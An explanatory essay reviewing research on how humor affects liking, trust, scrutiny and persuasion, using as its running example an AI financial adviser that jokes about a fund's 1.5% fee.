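# Humor as a lever for rapport and persuasion in conversations between humans and AI

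## What counts as humor in a conversation with an AI, and how might it influence someone?

Humor in conversation is anything a speaker says to amuse a listener. People joke to pass the time, soften bad news, make friends and sell things. AI chatbots and voice assistants now joke too, sometimes because a user asks and sometimes because a developer wanted a lively personality. Psychologists and marketing researchers have studied for decades how a joke changes what people think of a speaker and a message. Far fewer experiments have tested jokes told by machines, so much of what follows about AI is inferred from research on people.

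The definition depends on the aim to amuse, so a joke that falls flat still counts. Warren, Barsky and McGraw (2018), in their research review *Humor, Comedy, and Consumer Behavior*, point out that scholars have used "humor" to mean the joke, the amusement it causes, the act of joking and a personality trait. It is important to separate the joke from the amusement because failed jokes have their own effects. In one experiment they cite, people whose jokes amused nobody seemed less competent than people whose jokes worked. For a chatbot, "aim" has to be read loosely, because a language model may have no wish to amuse anyone. The aim may instead come from a developer's instructions, a user's request, or training that rewarded playful replies.

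Most explanations of what makes a remark funny begin with incongruity. Miczo and Zhao (2026), in *The Effects of Humor in the Media*, describe a model from 1972 in which the listener first notices that something does not fit and then finds an interpretation in which it does. In many jokes, the set-up is a plain statement of fact and the punchline introduces the incongruity. But incongruity alone is not enough, since a wrong figure on a bank statement is incongruous but not funny. The "benign violation" account, which Warren and colleagues adopt, adds that the listener must see both that something is wrong (an insult, an absurdity, a breach of logic or manners) and that it is harmless. The second judgment bears on persuasion because a listener who has just decided that one remark is harmless may assume the same of whatever comes next.

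### One fee, two replies

Suppose a person with $10,000 to invest asks an AI adviser where to put it, and the adviser recommends a fund that charges 1.5% of the balance every year. The plain version of the reply includes the sentence "The annual fee is 1.5%," while the joking version has "The annual fee is 1.5%, which is 1.5% more than anyone pays me."

Both versions give the fee correctly, and the joke adds no information about the fund. The fee still deserves some thought, because it comes to about $150 in the first year and over thirty years would leave the investor with roughly 36% less than the same investments with no fee.

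The salary joke is one of several kinds the adviser might have made. In 2003 the psychologist Rod Martin and colleagues sorted humor into four styles by crossing two questions: whether the humor serves the joker or the joker's relationships, and whether it is kindly or disparaging. Dregger, Petz and colleagues (2026), in *The Artificial Personality Model*, carry three of the four over to chatbots:

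- Affiliative humor eases the relationship. "Choosing a fund is like choosing a sofa: three weeks of research, then you get the one your friend has."
- Self-deprecating humor makes the speaker the butt, as the salary joke does. Martin's term is "self-defeating", which suits people who run themselves down to excess better than it suits a chatbot's light remark about its pay.
- Aggressive humor teases or mocks the listener or someone else. "Six years in an account that pays no interest? Your money must be very well rested."

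People use the fourth style, self-enhancing humor, to keep their own spirits up. Dregger and colleagues left it out because they did not want to assume that a machine has emotions to regulate.

### Liking the adviser and buying the fund

A joke might affect the investor in several ways that are often confused in everyday speech. Rapport is a feeling of ease, mutual attention and goodwill between the investor and the adviser. Liking is a favorable view of the adviser. Trust is a readiness to rely on what the adviser says. Persuasion is a change in the investor's attitude or belief about the fund, brought about by the conversation. Compliance is doing what the adviser asked, in this case buying the fund, whether or not any attitude has changed.

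Any of these can change without the others. The investor may enjoy the chat and like the adviser but buy nothing. A dull adviser with a good record can earn trust without warmth, and an irritating one can persuade with sound figures. Someone who wants to end the conversation may buy the fund despite thinking it a poor one.

Experiments among people show the same gaps. Warren and colleagues describe research on consumer complaints in which people liked a complainer more when the complaint was funny, but thought the complaint less urgent. They also describe a 1981 negotiation experiment by O'Quin and Aronoff, in which people accepted an offer more often when it came with the remark "I'll throw in my pet frog." Accepting the offer shows compliance, but not whether anyone came to think the price was fair.

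### Two routes to a changed mind

In *The Elaboration Likelihood Model of Persuasion* (1986), the psychologists Richard Petty and John Cacioppo set out the standard account of how a message changes attitudes, which distinguishes two routes. On the central route, a person thinks carefully about the arguments and judges them on their merits. On the peripheral route, a person responds to a simple cue, such as an attractive source or the number of arguments, without examining the arguments themselves. Petty and Cacioppo call careful thinking about the relevant information "elaboration." When that thinking involves checking whether a claim is true and an argument sound, it can more plainly be called scrutiny.

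Which route a person takes depends on their motivation and ability to scrutinize the message. People are more motivated when the topic matters to them, and less able when the message is hard to follow, they know little about the subject, or something distracts them. The two routes are the ends of a continuum, and most people usually fall somewhere between them, checking a few points and taking the rest on trust. Relying on cues is often sensible because people cannot scrutinize everything they hear.

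*The Elaboration Likelihood Model* (Petty, 2020) illustrates the difference with an experiment. Students read a case for raising tuition fees, either at their own university or at a distant one. Some got three strong arguments, some got three weak ones, and some got all six. Students who would be affected judged the arguments on their merits, while the others relied on the number of arguments, assuming that more was better.

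The route also affects what happens afterwards. According to Petty and Cacioppo, attitudes that people reach by weighing arguments last longer, resist later counterarguments better and predict behavior better than attitudes based on cues. On this view, an investor who bought the fund because the adviser was good company should be fairly easy to talk out of it later. But that helps little if the purchase takes one click and nobody raises the matter again.

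### From the joke to the decision

A joke can play more than one role in this scheme, so the question of whether humor persuades rarely has a single answer. The adviser's remark can affect the investor's decision in at least five ways, and not all of them make the investor more likely to buy.

Liking is the most familiar path. The investor smiles at the salary line, warms to the adviser and accepts the recommendation partly because of that warmth. Liking affects how the investor sees the recommendation as a whole without obscuring the fee, so the investor may still know what the fund costs. Because liking is a cue, it should have the most influence on someone who is asking idly and the least on someone who is moving a pension.

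Good mood is harder to classify, because Petty gives it several roles. When people are hardly thinking, mood works as a cue ("if I feel good, I must like it"). When they are thinking, it can bias their estimates, so that the fund seems more likely to earn back its fee. It can also make people think less. But Petty also reports that people in a good mood are more confident in the thoughts they have already had, so an investor who reads "1.5%", thinks "that's steep" and then laughs may hold the objection more firmly. It is uncertain how often mood has any of these effects, partly because researchers seldom measure it. Of the 34 experiments on humorous media that Miczo and Zhao reviewed, only five measured positive emotion after people had seen the material.

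Jokes also attract attention, and people remember them. Warren and colleagues stress that the funny part of a message gains this benefit at the expense of the rest, so the joke's position matters. Here the joke includes the fee, so the investor may remember 1.5% better than a reader of the plain version would, and in this respect the joke helps the investor. Had the adviser made the sofa joke instead and mentioned the fee two sentences later, the joke would have drawn attention away from the fee.

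The joke distracts the investor from objections right after the number. The investor has begun to wonder whether 1.5% is a lot, which is the start of counterarguing (thinking of objections to a message while receiving it), but then has to work out the punchline. Petty and Cacioppo list distraction among the things that limit a person's ability to scrutinize a message, even when the person is motivated to do so. Distraction ought to help a weak case most, since it would also interrupt some of the favorable thoughts that a strong case would prompt.

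The last path is that humor can make a listener take the matter less seriously, which can weaken persuasion. Amusement goes with a judgment that things are all right, and the listener may apply that judgment to the subject of the joke. Warren and colleagues cite findings that funny public-service announcements made the problems they addressed seem less important, and that funny complaints seemed less urgent. In the extreme case, called message discounting, the listener dismisses the message as "just a joke" and gives it no weight in forming a judgment. An adviser that joked about the recommendation itself ("Buy it, what's the worst that could happen?") might well sell less of the fund.

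The fee is a reason against buying, so if a joke leads the investor to take it less seriously, the sale becomes more likely. The same effect can hurt the persuader when the joke is about a reason to buy.

The position of a fact in a joke may also matter. Miczo and Zhao suggest that a listener can discount a punchline and still learn the facts in the set-up. The salary joke mentions the fee in the set-up, so the investor has a fair chance of learning the figure. In "What separates this fund from a savings account? A nicer brochure and 1.5% a year", the fee is in the punchline, and the investor could think the figure is just part of the joke.

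Both the idea of these paths and the evidence that people get distracted or discount a message come from research on human speakers, films and advertisements. Whether the paths apply to a chatbot depends on whether users respond to it, to any degree, as they would to a person.

### When the joker is a machine

In the 1990s Clifford Nass, Byron Reeves and colleagues argued that people automatically apply social rules to machines that give off social cues, a thesis known as "computers are social actors". *The User-In-Context Framework* (2026) summarizes the classic findings: people were polite to computers, applied gender stereotypes to them and favored computers on their own team, while denying that a computer deserved such treatment.

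In the best-known experiment, a 1994 study of politeness, participants took a lesson from a desktop computer and then rated its performance, either on that same machine or on an identical one in another room. Those who answered on the same machine rated it higher, 5.6 on average against 4.5, much as people go easier on a teacher who asks for feedback in person. Each group had only ten people. Heyselaar (2023), in *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers*, repeated the procedure with 132 people and found no difference, with both groups averaging 5.7.

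Heyselaar explains the failure by saying that the effect holds only for new technology and fades as people get used to it. A chance result in the small original study would explain the numbers equally well. Either way, the failure bears only indirectly on chatbots. Following the original script, the computer never called itself "I", never used the participant's name and showed no emotion, whereas a joking chatbot usually does at least some of these things. *Linguistic perspective-taking in verbal communication with LLMs* predicts that social responses to chatbots will persist because the technology is still new and gives richer social cues than a desktop computer, but the first reason will stop applying once chatbots are no longer new. *The impact of college students' social anxiety on human-machine trust* describes a revised theory in which people who deal with machines often enough develop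 separate habits for them instead of using the ones they have for people.

Even a user who responds socially to an AI may take its jokes differently than a person's. Between people, joking signals intelligence and an interest in the other person, but a user who knows that the adviser is software has reason to doubt at least the interest. That doubt may not matter much. *Talking Past the Machine* (2026) notes that users judge polite systems more trustworthy even though nothing social lies behind the politeness, and jokes could work the same way.

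The direct evidence concerns how funny people find AI jokes, not whether the jokes persuade them. In *Perceptions of AI engaging in human expression* (Bower and Steyvers, 2021), 43 people rated jokes and guessed whether a human or an AI had written them. They attributed the funny jokes to humans and the weak ones to AI, including many weak ones that humans had written. Another 83 people then rated the jokes with labels attached. The same human-written jokes scored 2.83 out of 5 when labeled "human" and 2.77 when labeled "AI", a difference that could be due to chance. *Evaluating Human Perception and Bias in AI-Generated Humor* (Joshi, 2025), a study with 174 participants, however, found that AI jokes did better when people did not know the source.

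The quality of the jokes may explain part of the disagreement. In an advertising study by Mroz-Gorgon and Skowron, people marked an AI author down more than a human one for a weaker joke, but rated the two about the same for a funnier one. If that holds generally, joking is riskier for an AI adviser than for a human one mainly when the joke is bad.

An AI can also make jokes that only a machine can make. In interviews for *Not Human, Funnier* (2026), a study of AI stand-up comedy, audience members praised material in which the AI joked openly as a machine instead of pretending to be human. They were less keen on routines about being overworked or badly treated by people, which one described as "just complaining". The adviser's joke about its pay falls somewhere between these two kinds of material.

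## Among people, does humor increase liking, agreement and compliance?

On average, humorous messages persuade people slightly more than serious ones, but the effect varies widely. Joking can win a bargainer noticeably better terms, but it can also leave a shop assistant's customers less satisfied. Liking varies too, since viewers can enjoy a funny advertisement without liking the company more. All of these studies looked at people joking with other people or writing jokes for them, and none tested a machine.

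### How large is the average effect?

The broadest estimate comes from *A Priest, a Rabbi, and a Minister Walk into a Bar* (Walter, Cody and colleagues, 2018), a meta-analysis that combined the results of 89 studies from several fields. It found a correlation of r = .13 between humor and persuasion, on a scale from -1 to 1 where 0 would mean that humor made no difference.

For groups of equal size, a correlation of .13 converts to a d of about 0.26, using the formula d = 2r/√(1 − r²). This means the two group averages differ by about 0.26 standard deviations. Psychologists usually call a d of 0.2 small and 0.5 medium. Humor accounts for under 2% of the variation in people's responses (r² = .0169).

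Suppose 200 people hear the fund recommendation, half of them with a joke, and 100 of the 200 buy. With an r of .13, about 56.5% of those who heard the joke would buy, against 43.5% of those who did not. If only 10% bought overall, the same r would mean that about 14% bought with the joke and 6% without. An effect of this size does little to predict whether any one investor will buy, but it could still matter to a company that talks to millions of them.

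Walter and colleagues also report separate correlations for what people learned, thought and intended to do. The other columns below are calculated from r in the same way, and the last one assumes that half of all people say yes.

| Outcome | r | d | Share of variation | Successes per hundred, with and without humor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persuasion overall | .13 | 0.26 | 1.7% | 56.5 and 43.5 |
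| Knowledge | .23 | 0.47 | 5.3% | 61.5 and 38.5 |
| Attitudes | .12 | 0.24 | 1.4% | 56 and 44 |
| Behavioral intent | .09 | 0.18 | 0.8% | 54.5 and 45.5 |

Humor seems to help people learn what a message contains more than it persuades them. Its effect is weakest on intentions, which are only what people say they will do. If these averages applied to the investor, a joke would help them remember the reply more than it would help the sale.

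Effects of this size are normal in research on persuasive messages. Across 30 choices a writer can make, such as telling a story or putting the case more forcefully, the median r is about .10, based on 1,149 studies. Results vary so much between studies that, for 28 of the 30 choices, the range in which a new study's result should fall includes both negative and positive values. A small positive average therefore doesn't reliably predict whether a particular joke will help.

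Because r compares two versions of a message, it doesn't measure how persuasive either one is. A fund with an excellent record might sell well both with and without the joke, and r would be close to zero if sales were about the same.

### Funny advertisements and satirical news

In a meta-analysis of 369 correlations from advertising research, funny ads got more attention, improved people's mood and made them like the ad more. They also improved attitudes to the brand and intentions to buy, but the effect on liking for the ad was twice as large as on liking for the brand. Humor did not make people like the advertiser any more, and it made the source seem less credible.

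If the same held for the investor, they might enjoy the adviser's reply and feel a little better about the fund, but trust the adviser less. However, viewers usually never talk to the company behind an advertisement. In a conversation, the listener is dealing with whoever made the joke, so there is more reason to expect the joke to affect how the listener feels about them.

The advertising data also give no evidence that humor changes people's favorable or unfavorable thoughts about an ad. This counts against the idea that jokes persuade by interrupting people as they think of counterarguments, though ads for products like soap may not provoke many objections anyway.

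The two meta-analyses disagree about how funny a message should be. Walter and colleagues found an inverted U, in which persuasion rises with the intensity of the humor up to a point and then falls. In the advertising meta-analysis, attitudes to the brand keep improving as the ad gets funnier. One possible explanation is that brand attitudes depend mostly on feeling, so more amusement always helps, whereas learning from a message or acting on it requires some attention to the parts that are not funny. Nobody has tested that explanation against the obvious alternative that the two meta-analyses pooled different studies.

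Humor can make people like a product even when the joke has nothing to do with it. *Practical Humor*, a chapter of the book *Humor 101*, describes a 2009 experiment by Strick and colleagues, who created an online magazine that showed products such as pens, scissors and energy drinks beside either witty cartoons or bland drawings. Participants liked the products beside the cartoons more and said they would rather have one of those as a prize. Psychologists call this evaluative conditioning, in which people's feelings about one thing carry over to something shown next to it. But most people have no strong views about pens, and a cartoon would probably have less effect on how they feel about a product such as a pension fund.

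Satirical news is a harder case for humor because it tries to change opinions people already hold. *How satirical news impacts affective responses, learning, and persuasion* (2022) combines 70 studies with 22,969 participants and finds only limited evidence that satire persuades. Compared with regular news containing similar information, satire put people in a better mood but also made them more likely to discount the message as a joke. People learned more from satire than from messages with no relevant information, but no more than from regular news, so what they learn from satire seems to come from its information rather than its humor.

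### Jokes in bargaining

Bargaining experiments are closer to a conversation with an adviser than ads and news items are, because one party jokes and the other then has to make a decision that affects them both. Ads and news items cannot respond to the person watching them.

In O'Quin and Aronoff's pet frog experiment, according to *Practical Humor*, participants haggled over a painting with a seller working for the researchers. Buyers who heard the frog joke along with the final offer paid more than buyers who heard no joke. So hearing the joke left buyers worse off, at least within the exercise.

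Liking is one explanation for the buyer's compliance, but *Practical Humor* offers another. Jokingly throwing in a frog implies that the two sides are close to agreement and that a few dollars are not worth a fight. The buyer can then give way without looking weak. If this is right, a joke can produce compliance without making the buyer like the seller or think better of the painting.

Kurtzberg, Naquin and Belkin (2009) studied negotiation by email, where people get few of the friendly signals they get in person. In an experiment with 122 executive MBA students, pairs that began with humor trusted each other more, were happier with the outcome and reached deals worth more to the two sides combined. The person who started the joking also did better individually. The blog post *Can humor make you a better negotiator?* describes what appears to be the same experiment. In it, one person in each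 humor pair sent the other an inoffensive cartoon about negotiation before they began, while the other pairs started negotiating right away.

The larger deals came from issues on which both sides wanted the same thing. Negotiators often miss these issues because each assumes the other wants the opposite. Pairs that began with humor explored them more, so the joke seems to have helped them notice where they wanted the same thing.

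A further experiment, with 216 MBA students, used a negotiation in which every gain for one side was a loss for the other. Humor made first offers more likely to fall in the range that both sides could accept, and the final settlements were closer to an even split. In the pet frog experiment, by contrast, the joke moved the price in the joker's favor. How these findings apply to the investor depends on whether the conversation is more like a negotiation in which both sides can gain or one in which they can't. Finding a fund that suits the investor's plans can benefit both sides, but every extra dollar in fees comes out of the investor's pocket.

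A larger and more recent experiment, reported in *A little humor goes a long way?* (Garnier, Hamstra and colleagues, 2024), involved a single offer with no haggling. The researchers asked 589 people to imagine selling a wardrobe on an online marketplace. When the buyer's message included a joke, 82% accepted the offer, compared with 62% when it did not. If the two groups were about the same size, this corresponds to an r of about .22, well above the average of .13. Sellers saw the joking buyer as friendlier, which seems to explain the result, and they did not find the joke impertinent, though the researchers had thought they might. Garnier and colleagues warn that buyers could use humor to manipulate sellers into worse deals. However, the sellers might have held out for more if they had really owned the wardrobe.

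Even aggressive humor can help a bargainer if it targets a third party. *Sticks and Stones*, by Bitterly, Yip and Schweitzer, reports three experiments in which participants received a message from a partner secretly working for the researchers. In one, the partner mocked the experimenter's fanny pack before a negotiation, and participants made better opening offers than those who read no such remark.

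Another experiment used the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide a sum and neither player gets anything if the other rejects the proposal. The researchers put a typo at the top of the screen, "Blue Player Massage" instead of "Message". In the humor condition, the partner joked about the typo and asked whether the experimenter had heard of spell check before asking for an offer, while in the control condition the partner just asked for an offer. The joke raised the average offer from 5.4 to 6.0 tokens and participants' rating of how close they felt to their partner from 1.2 to 2.3 on a seven-point scale.

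Bitterly and colleagues argue that mocking a third party lets a negotiator seem tough and still grow closer to the other side, although toughness usually damages the relationship. But when they replaced the joke with an offensive one, offers were 4.3 tokens, compared with 5.1 in the control group. The offensive joke lowered offers slightly more than the milder one had raised them, although the comparison is rough because the results come from separate experiments and the researchers' poster does not give sample sizes.

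Aggressive humor may also influence people for reasons other than closeness. Janes and Olson, in *Is It You or Is It Me?*, had participants listen to humor that ridiculed another person, the speaker or nobody. In two studies, people who had heard someone else ridiculed conformed more to the opinions that the researchers attributed to others, probably because they did not want to be the next target. If so, aggressive humor could produce agreement without liking.

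Several of these experiments don't separate humor from friendliness. A buyer who jokes is also being sociable, and a negotiator who sends a cartoon has made a friendly gesture before asking for anything. The comparison groups in the cartoon and typo experiments got no friendly remark at all. A sentence about the weather might have had some of the same effect. To separate the two, researchers would need a third group that received an equally warm message without a joke.

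### Jokes from waiters and shop staff

Service workers joke with customers for much the same reasons that a company might want its AI adviser to joke. In *Waiter, there's a fly in my soup!*, Seiter and Weger (2023) ran a field experiment in which food servers tried different ways of getting customers to like them. Humor and agreeing with customers' opinions each raised tips compared with ordinary service. Compliments and exaggerated agreement made no significant difference.

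This is stronger evidence about behavior than an imagined wardrobe sale, because the customers were spending their own money and had no reason to suspect an experiment. But a tip is a reward for the server, so the result does not show that joking servers could have persuaded customers to order a more expensive bottle of wine.

In shops, jokes have had the opposite effect. *Jokes in the store and its effects on customer satisfaction* (Söderlund, Oikarinen and Heikka, 2017) compared face-to-face conversations in which an employee did or did not tell jokes. The jokes lowered satisfaction, even when they were related to what the employee was talking about. Customers felt that the employee's message was less relevant to them, which accounted for the drop. The jokes did not change how customers felt emotionally. Two later experiments in other service settings also found lower satisfaction, and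 in those the jokes reduced positive feelings.

These findings are surprising given that humor in advertising reliably cheers people up. The difference may be that people watching an ad have not asked for anything. A customer who asks about a washing machine wants information, and a joke distracts from it. The same could be true of someone who asks where to invest $10,000.

By contrast, *The effect of humour usage on customer's service experiences*, a survey of 252 retail customers, found that employees' humor went with more favorable ratings of the encounter. Customers enjoyed jokes about others more than employees' jokes about themselves. The survey can't establish whether humor caused the higher ratings, because staff may joke more with customers who already seem to be enjoying themselves. Customers with a good sense of humor were also more likely to notice humor, and they may be easier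 to please. The experiments by Söderlund and colleagues are better evidence on whether jokes cause satisfaction, but they may not capture how good salespeople joke.

Timing could explain part of the difference. *Practical Humor* describes recordings of business negotiations in which laughter regularly marked the move from preliminary talk to serious bargaining. Researchers in another study filmed a salesperson and a customer who met several times in a camera shop, and found that they used humor to ease tension after one of them turned down an offer. A joke interrupts very little at those moments, but in the middle of an explanation it may interrupt what matters to the customer.

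### Jokes that fail

Humor is risky because jokes can fail. *The Interpersonal Consequences Of Humor* (Bitterly, 2018) lists three ways this can happen. A joke can be so mild that nobody realizes it was meant to be funny, recognizable as a joke but dull, or offensive. The joker cannot know in advance whether a joke will succeed, especially with strangers.

That risk affects how people judge the joker. Across eight experiments, Bitterly and colleagues found that telling a joke made people seem more confident whether or not the joke was appropriate, presumably because joking takes nerve. Successful jokes also made them seem more competent and raised their status, meaning how much the group respected them. Inappropriate jokes made them seem less competent and lowered their status.

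Career advisers seem to think joking in a job interview is too risky. Bitterly contacted advisers at the 60 top-ranked American universities, and 75% of those who answered advised students against telling jokes in interviews, while 10% were in favor. But when he asked for cases in which a student had lost the chance of a job by joking, only two advisers could think of one. Bitterly takes this as a sign that people overestimate the danger. He may be right, but those two advisers made up 7% of the sample, so only about 30 people answered, and employers rarely tell rejected candidates which remark hurt their chances.

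A joke can also improve people's impression of a speaker while making the speaker less believable. *The impression management benefits of humorous self-disclosures* (Bitterly and Schweitzer, 2019) reports five studies of people revealing something unflattering about themselves. Adding humor made them seem warmer and more competent, but it also made the admission seem less true. This is useful to a job candidate with a weakness to admit. It could be a problem for the investor, because the salary joke comes with an unwelcome fact. If the same effect applied, the investor would think better of the adviser but have some doubt that the fee was really that high.

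According to *Practical Humor*, workers who see their leader's humor as positive tend to rate the leader as more capable, while those whose leaders make aggressive jokes rate them as less capable. Both patterns appear stronger for female leaders. These findings are mostly correlations, and workers who already dislike a leader probably judge that leader's jokes more harshly.

### Which jokes work on which people?

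A joke's effect can depend on the audience. Walter and colleagues found that humor related to the message works better on people who care a lot about the subject. This fits the two-route account of persuasion, since a joke that makes a point can add to the case, while an unrelated joke gives a careful listener nothing to consider.

*Health message outcomes of humor appeals* (2026), a systematic review of health communication, recommends humor especially for audiences who lack the motivation or ability to process a health message. This is compatible with the previous finding, despite the apparent conflict. An indifferent audience might ignore a serious leaflet, so almost any joke that gets their attention is an improvement, whereas an involved audience is already reading and needs the joke to be relevant. The review also advises caution with young people and parents, and with severe or high-risk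 conditions.

Relevant jokes do not always work, as the shop experiments showed. It probably matters whether the joke tells listeners something they want to know or is only about the same subject as the message. The adviser's salary joke, for example, is about fees, but it does not help anyone decide whether 1.5% is a fair price.

What the audience already believes may matter more than the joke. Gutierrez (2026), in *Understanding the many uses of humor*, describes research by Nicholas Carcioppolo, a communication researcher at the University of Miami, and four graduate students. They divided people according to whether they favored the behavior that a message recommended and whether that attitude was part of their values:

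- "Differentiators" oppose the behavior because of their values.
- "Compliers" oppose it, but for reasons unrelated to their values, and may give in to social pressure.
- "Reasoners" favor it without caring very much.
- "Identifiers" favor it because of their values, and may adopt it without any message at all.

Participants then saw social media posts that contained a joke mocking people who disagreed, a friendlier joke or no joke. For an invented coffee brand, the mocking version was "There is no such thing as strong coffee. Just Weak People." A post promoting flu vaccination made fun of the belief that vaccines contain microchips: "Nobody's giving out free microchips in this economy."

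Across all the topics, identifiers found the posts funniest and differentiators found them least funny. Mockery was an especially poor way to reach differentiators, who could take it as a personal attack. The researchers recommend concentrating on the two groups in the middle.

This result also complicates a common finding in the field, that people who are amused by a message agree with it more. People who found the posts funny had more favorable attitudes and intentions, but the people who already agreed were the most likely to laugh. Some of the link between amusement and agreement must therefore come from agreement making the joke funnier. Studies can avoid this problem by comparing everyone who received a joke, amused or not, with everyone who did not.

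The persuasiveness of satire also varies by audience. *How satirical news impacts affective responses, learning, and persuasion* reports that satire was more persuasive among Republicans than among other voters, among students than in the general population, and on television than in print or online. It was also more persuasive when it targeted people or groups.

Research on other kinds of message gives little reason to expect that such details can predict when a joke will work. When researchers take account of the audience or the type of message, even the most favorable condition they find typically adds only about .06 to r, and the results usually still range from negative to positive. Perhaps the important differences are hard to record, such as how good the joke was.

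### Why are so few of the experiments conversations?

In their published review of 47 articles, Miczo and Zhao report that most experiments on humor in the media compare funny content with unfunny content. An earlier version of the review covered 34 studies, of which 15 used existing material from traditional media, such as television clips, and only four used material the researchers had written. Few measured interpersonal outcomes such as liking and trust.

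Researchers have practical reasons to use television clips and student participants. A clip is the same for every participant, and hundreds of people can watch it in an afternoon. Conversations vary, so researchers have to train someone to deliver the joke the same way each time, and that person may smile more when they know a joke is coming. Students are also the easiest people for university researchers to recruit.

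A ready-made comedy sketch differs from a documentary in its performers, pace and amount of information, as well as its humor. If viewers of the sketch are more persuaded, any of these differences could be the reason. A better test uses a matched pair of replies with identical content, one with humor and one without.

The reliance on students could make humor seem more powerful than it is, because satire persuades students more than it persuades other adults. The reliance on one-way messages could understate humor's effect in conversation, where a speaker can notice that a joke has annoyed someone and stop, or that it has worked and make another. It could also overstate the effect, because someone watching an ad cannot ask a question and get a joke for an answer, which is roughly what customers in Söderlund and colleagues' study disliked.

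## Does a joke make people examine a message less critically?

A joke can keep people from objecting to a message, but it can also lead them to disbelieve the message, take its subject less seriously or resent it. Only some of these reactions help a persuader, which may partly explain why humor's average effect is so small. Researchers have tested for these reactions mostly in students, using ads, posters and comedy that people wrote, and none of the experiments involved an AI.

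### Do jokes distract people from objecting?

The claim that humor makes people less resistant to persuasion owes much to *Those who laugh are defenseless* (Strick, Holland and colleagues, 2012). Jokes are distracting and pleasant. To find out which quality lowers resistance to advertising, the researchers compared jokes with material that was only distracting and material that was only pleasant.

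*Humour reduces our resistance to aggressive marketing* (Jarrett, 2012) describes two of the three experiments. In one, 86 Dutch students saw pictures of 12 foreign peppermint brands, each with a short text. Beforehand, the researchers had put half of the students on guard by telling them that a cunning supermarket manager involved in the study planned to bombard students with ads and was even willing to use subliminal messages.

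Three minutes after seeing the brands, the students sorted words into positive and negative ones, with a brand flashing on the screen before each word. A brand with pleasant associations should make a positive word easier to recognize, so the test picks up feelings about a brand without asking for an opinion. Students who were on guard tended to form negative associations with the brands, but some of the texts prevented this:

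| Text beside the brand | Distracting? | Pleasant? | Prevented negative associations? | Added positive associations? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joke | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Simple math problem | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Pleasant, unfunny text | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Neutral text | No | No | No | No |

The math problems protected the brands as the jokes did, though they had none of the jokes' charm, so it was distraction that lowered the students' guard. The pleasure of the joke separately made the brand more appealing, whether or not the students were on guard.

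The other experiment paired energy drinks with pictures instead of texts and asked students how many discount coupons they wanted for each brand. Students who were on guard favored the drinks that had appeared with funny pictures or distracting neutral ones. The more resistance students reported, the more they tended to favor the drinks with funny pictures. In a later review of their research, Strick, Holland and colleagues treat distraction and pleasure as independent ways humor helps a brand.

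These are careful experiments, but the students had no argument to examine, because a picture of a peppermint packet contains no claim. The distraction kept a general suspicion of the advertiser from affecting how the students saw the product, which is different from keeping someone from noticing a bad argument. If the investor with $10,000 already distrusts financial advisers, a joke might keep that distrust from affecting how they see the fund, but the experiments give no reason to think it would make them misjudge a fee of 1.5%.

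Distraction also has a drawback for the advertiser. According to Jarrett, students remembered brands less well when funny material accompanied them. In *Exploring memory for product names advertised with humour*, Hansen, Strick and colleagues likewise found that humor improved memory for the ads but impaired memory for the products. This seems to conflict with the meta-analysis in which humor helped people learn what a message contained. The results may differ because a joke in an ad often has nothing to do with the product's name, while a joke in an educational message may include the information people need to learn.

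Political comedy makes claims that people can dispute. In *The Privileged Role of the Late-Night Joke* (2008), the communication researcher Dannagal Young compared late-night political jokes with serious versions and had people list their thoughts. The jokes drew fewer objections. Young argues that working out a joke takes mental effort, which leaves less for arguing with its premise. For example, a joke about a senator's laziness only makes sense if the listener briefly assumes that the senator is lazy.

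But a list of thoughts can't show why an objection is missing. The listener may have been too busy with the punchline to think of one, or may have thought of one and felt silly writing a rebuttal to a joke.

Lyttle (2001), in *The effectiveness of humor in persuasion*, tried to separate the possible reasons by using different kinds of humor. A group of 148 Canadian business students took part in an ethics training exercise that the defense company Lockheed Martin used with its own staff. It featured the cartoon characters Dilbert and Dogbert, with Dogbert making wisecracks about the ethical dilemmas. Lyttle expected each part of the humor to persuade in its own way:

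- The drawings would make people like the source.
- The ironic wisecracks would distract people from counterarguments.
- Drawings and wisecracks together, which amounted to self-deprecating humor, would make the source more credible.

Removing the drawings had little effect on how persuasive the exercise was. Removing the wisecracks had a larger effect, and interfering with the self-deprecating combination had the largest. This suggests that liking a cartoon does little to persuade people, and that an adviser's jokes at its own expense might persuade more than its other jokes.

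However, removing a wisecrack shows only that it helped, not how. It could have helped by distracting people, keeping them awake during a training session or making the company seem less preachy. The predictions were also somewhat flexible, since Lyttle expected in a dissertation on the same subject that the drawings would work through a good mood rather than liking.

### Do people set the message aside as a joke?

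A joke can reduce objections by distracting listeners, which makes them less able to object, or through message discounting, in which they see no point in arguing with something nobody meant seriously. The difference matters for persuasion because a distracted listener may accept a claim they would otherwise have rejected, while a listener who discounts the claim has not accepted it.

*All Joking Aside* (Nabi, Moyer-Gusé and Byrne, 2007) tested this idea in two studies of humorous messages about social issues, with 212 and 204 students. Humor was associated with closer processing of the message and less counterarguing, but also with more discounting of the message, so it did not immediately increase persuasion.

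A joke can lead people to process a message more closely and still argue against it less, because understanding a joke takes a different kind of effort from checking whether it is fair. People can follow a comedian's routine word by word and enjoy it without ever asking whether the statistics are right. This is a problem for researchers who treat close attention as a sign of scrutiny.

A persuasive effect did appear a week later. Psychologists call this a sleeper effect, and the usual explanation is that people remember a claim longer than they remember their reason for dismissing it. Suppose the adviser says, "This fund has never met a recession it didn't like." The investor laughs and gives the line no weight. A week later, the investor may vaguely remember that the fund does well in recessions but have forgotten that the only source was a joke. If this happened often, a survey taken right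 after a conversation would underestimate how much a joke persuades.

There is little support for a sleeper effect, though. Walter and colleagues' meta-analysis of research on humor and persuasion did not find one. An average across many studies could miss an effect that needs special conditions, such as a claim that people dismiss but still remember, so the meta-analysis doesn't rule out an effect of the week's delay in Nabi and colleagues' work. But it does mean nobody should assume that discounted jokes will persuade people later.

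A large study in Germany found the more ordinary pattern, in which a message's effect appears at once and then fades. *Increasing the willingness to participate in organ donation through humorous health communication* (Betsch, Schmid-Küpke and colleagues, 2020) reports a survey of 3,964 people at two performances of a comedy show by a well-known physician. One performance included ten minutes of jokes and facts about organ donation. Afterwards that audience had more positive attitudes to donation and stronger intentions to make a decision about it. Four weeks later both had dropped but were still above their starting level. Only 513 people filled in all three questionnaires, and they may have been unusually interested in the subject. The audience also knew that a doctor was giving them real information, so they may have discounted little of it to begin with.

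Whether people get distracted or discount the message may depend on the kind of joke. In *Humor Works in Funny Ways*, LaMarre, Landreville and colleagues compared gentle satire with harsher satire, using animated cartoons in one study and clips from *The Daily Show* and *The Colbert Report* in another. Their results suggest that the tone of satire influences which of these happens and how closely people examine the arguments.

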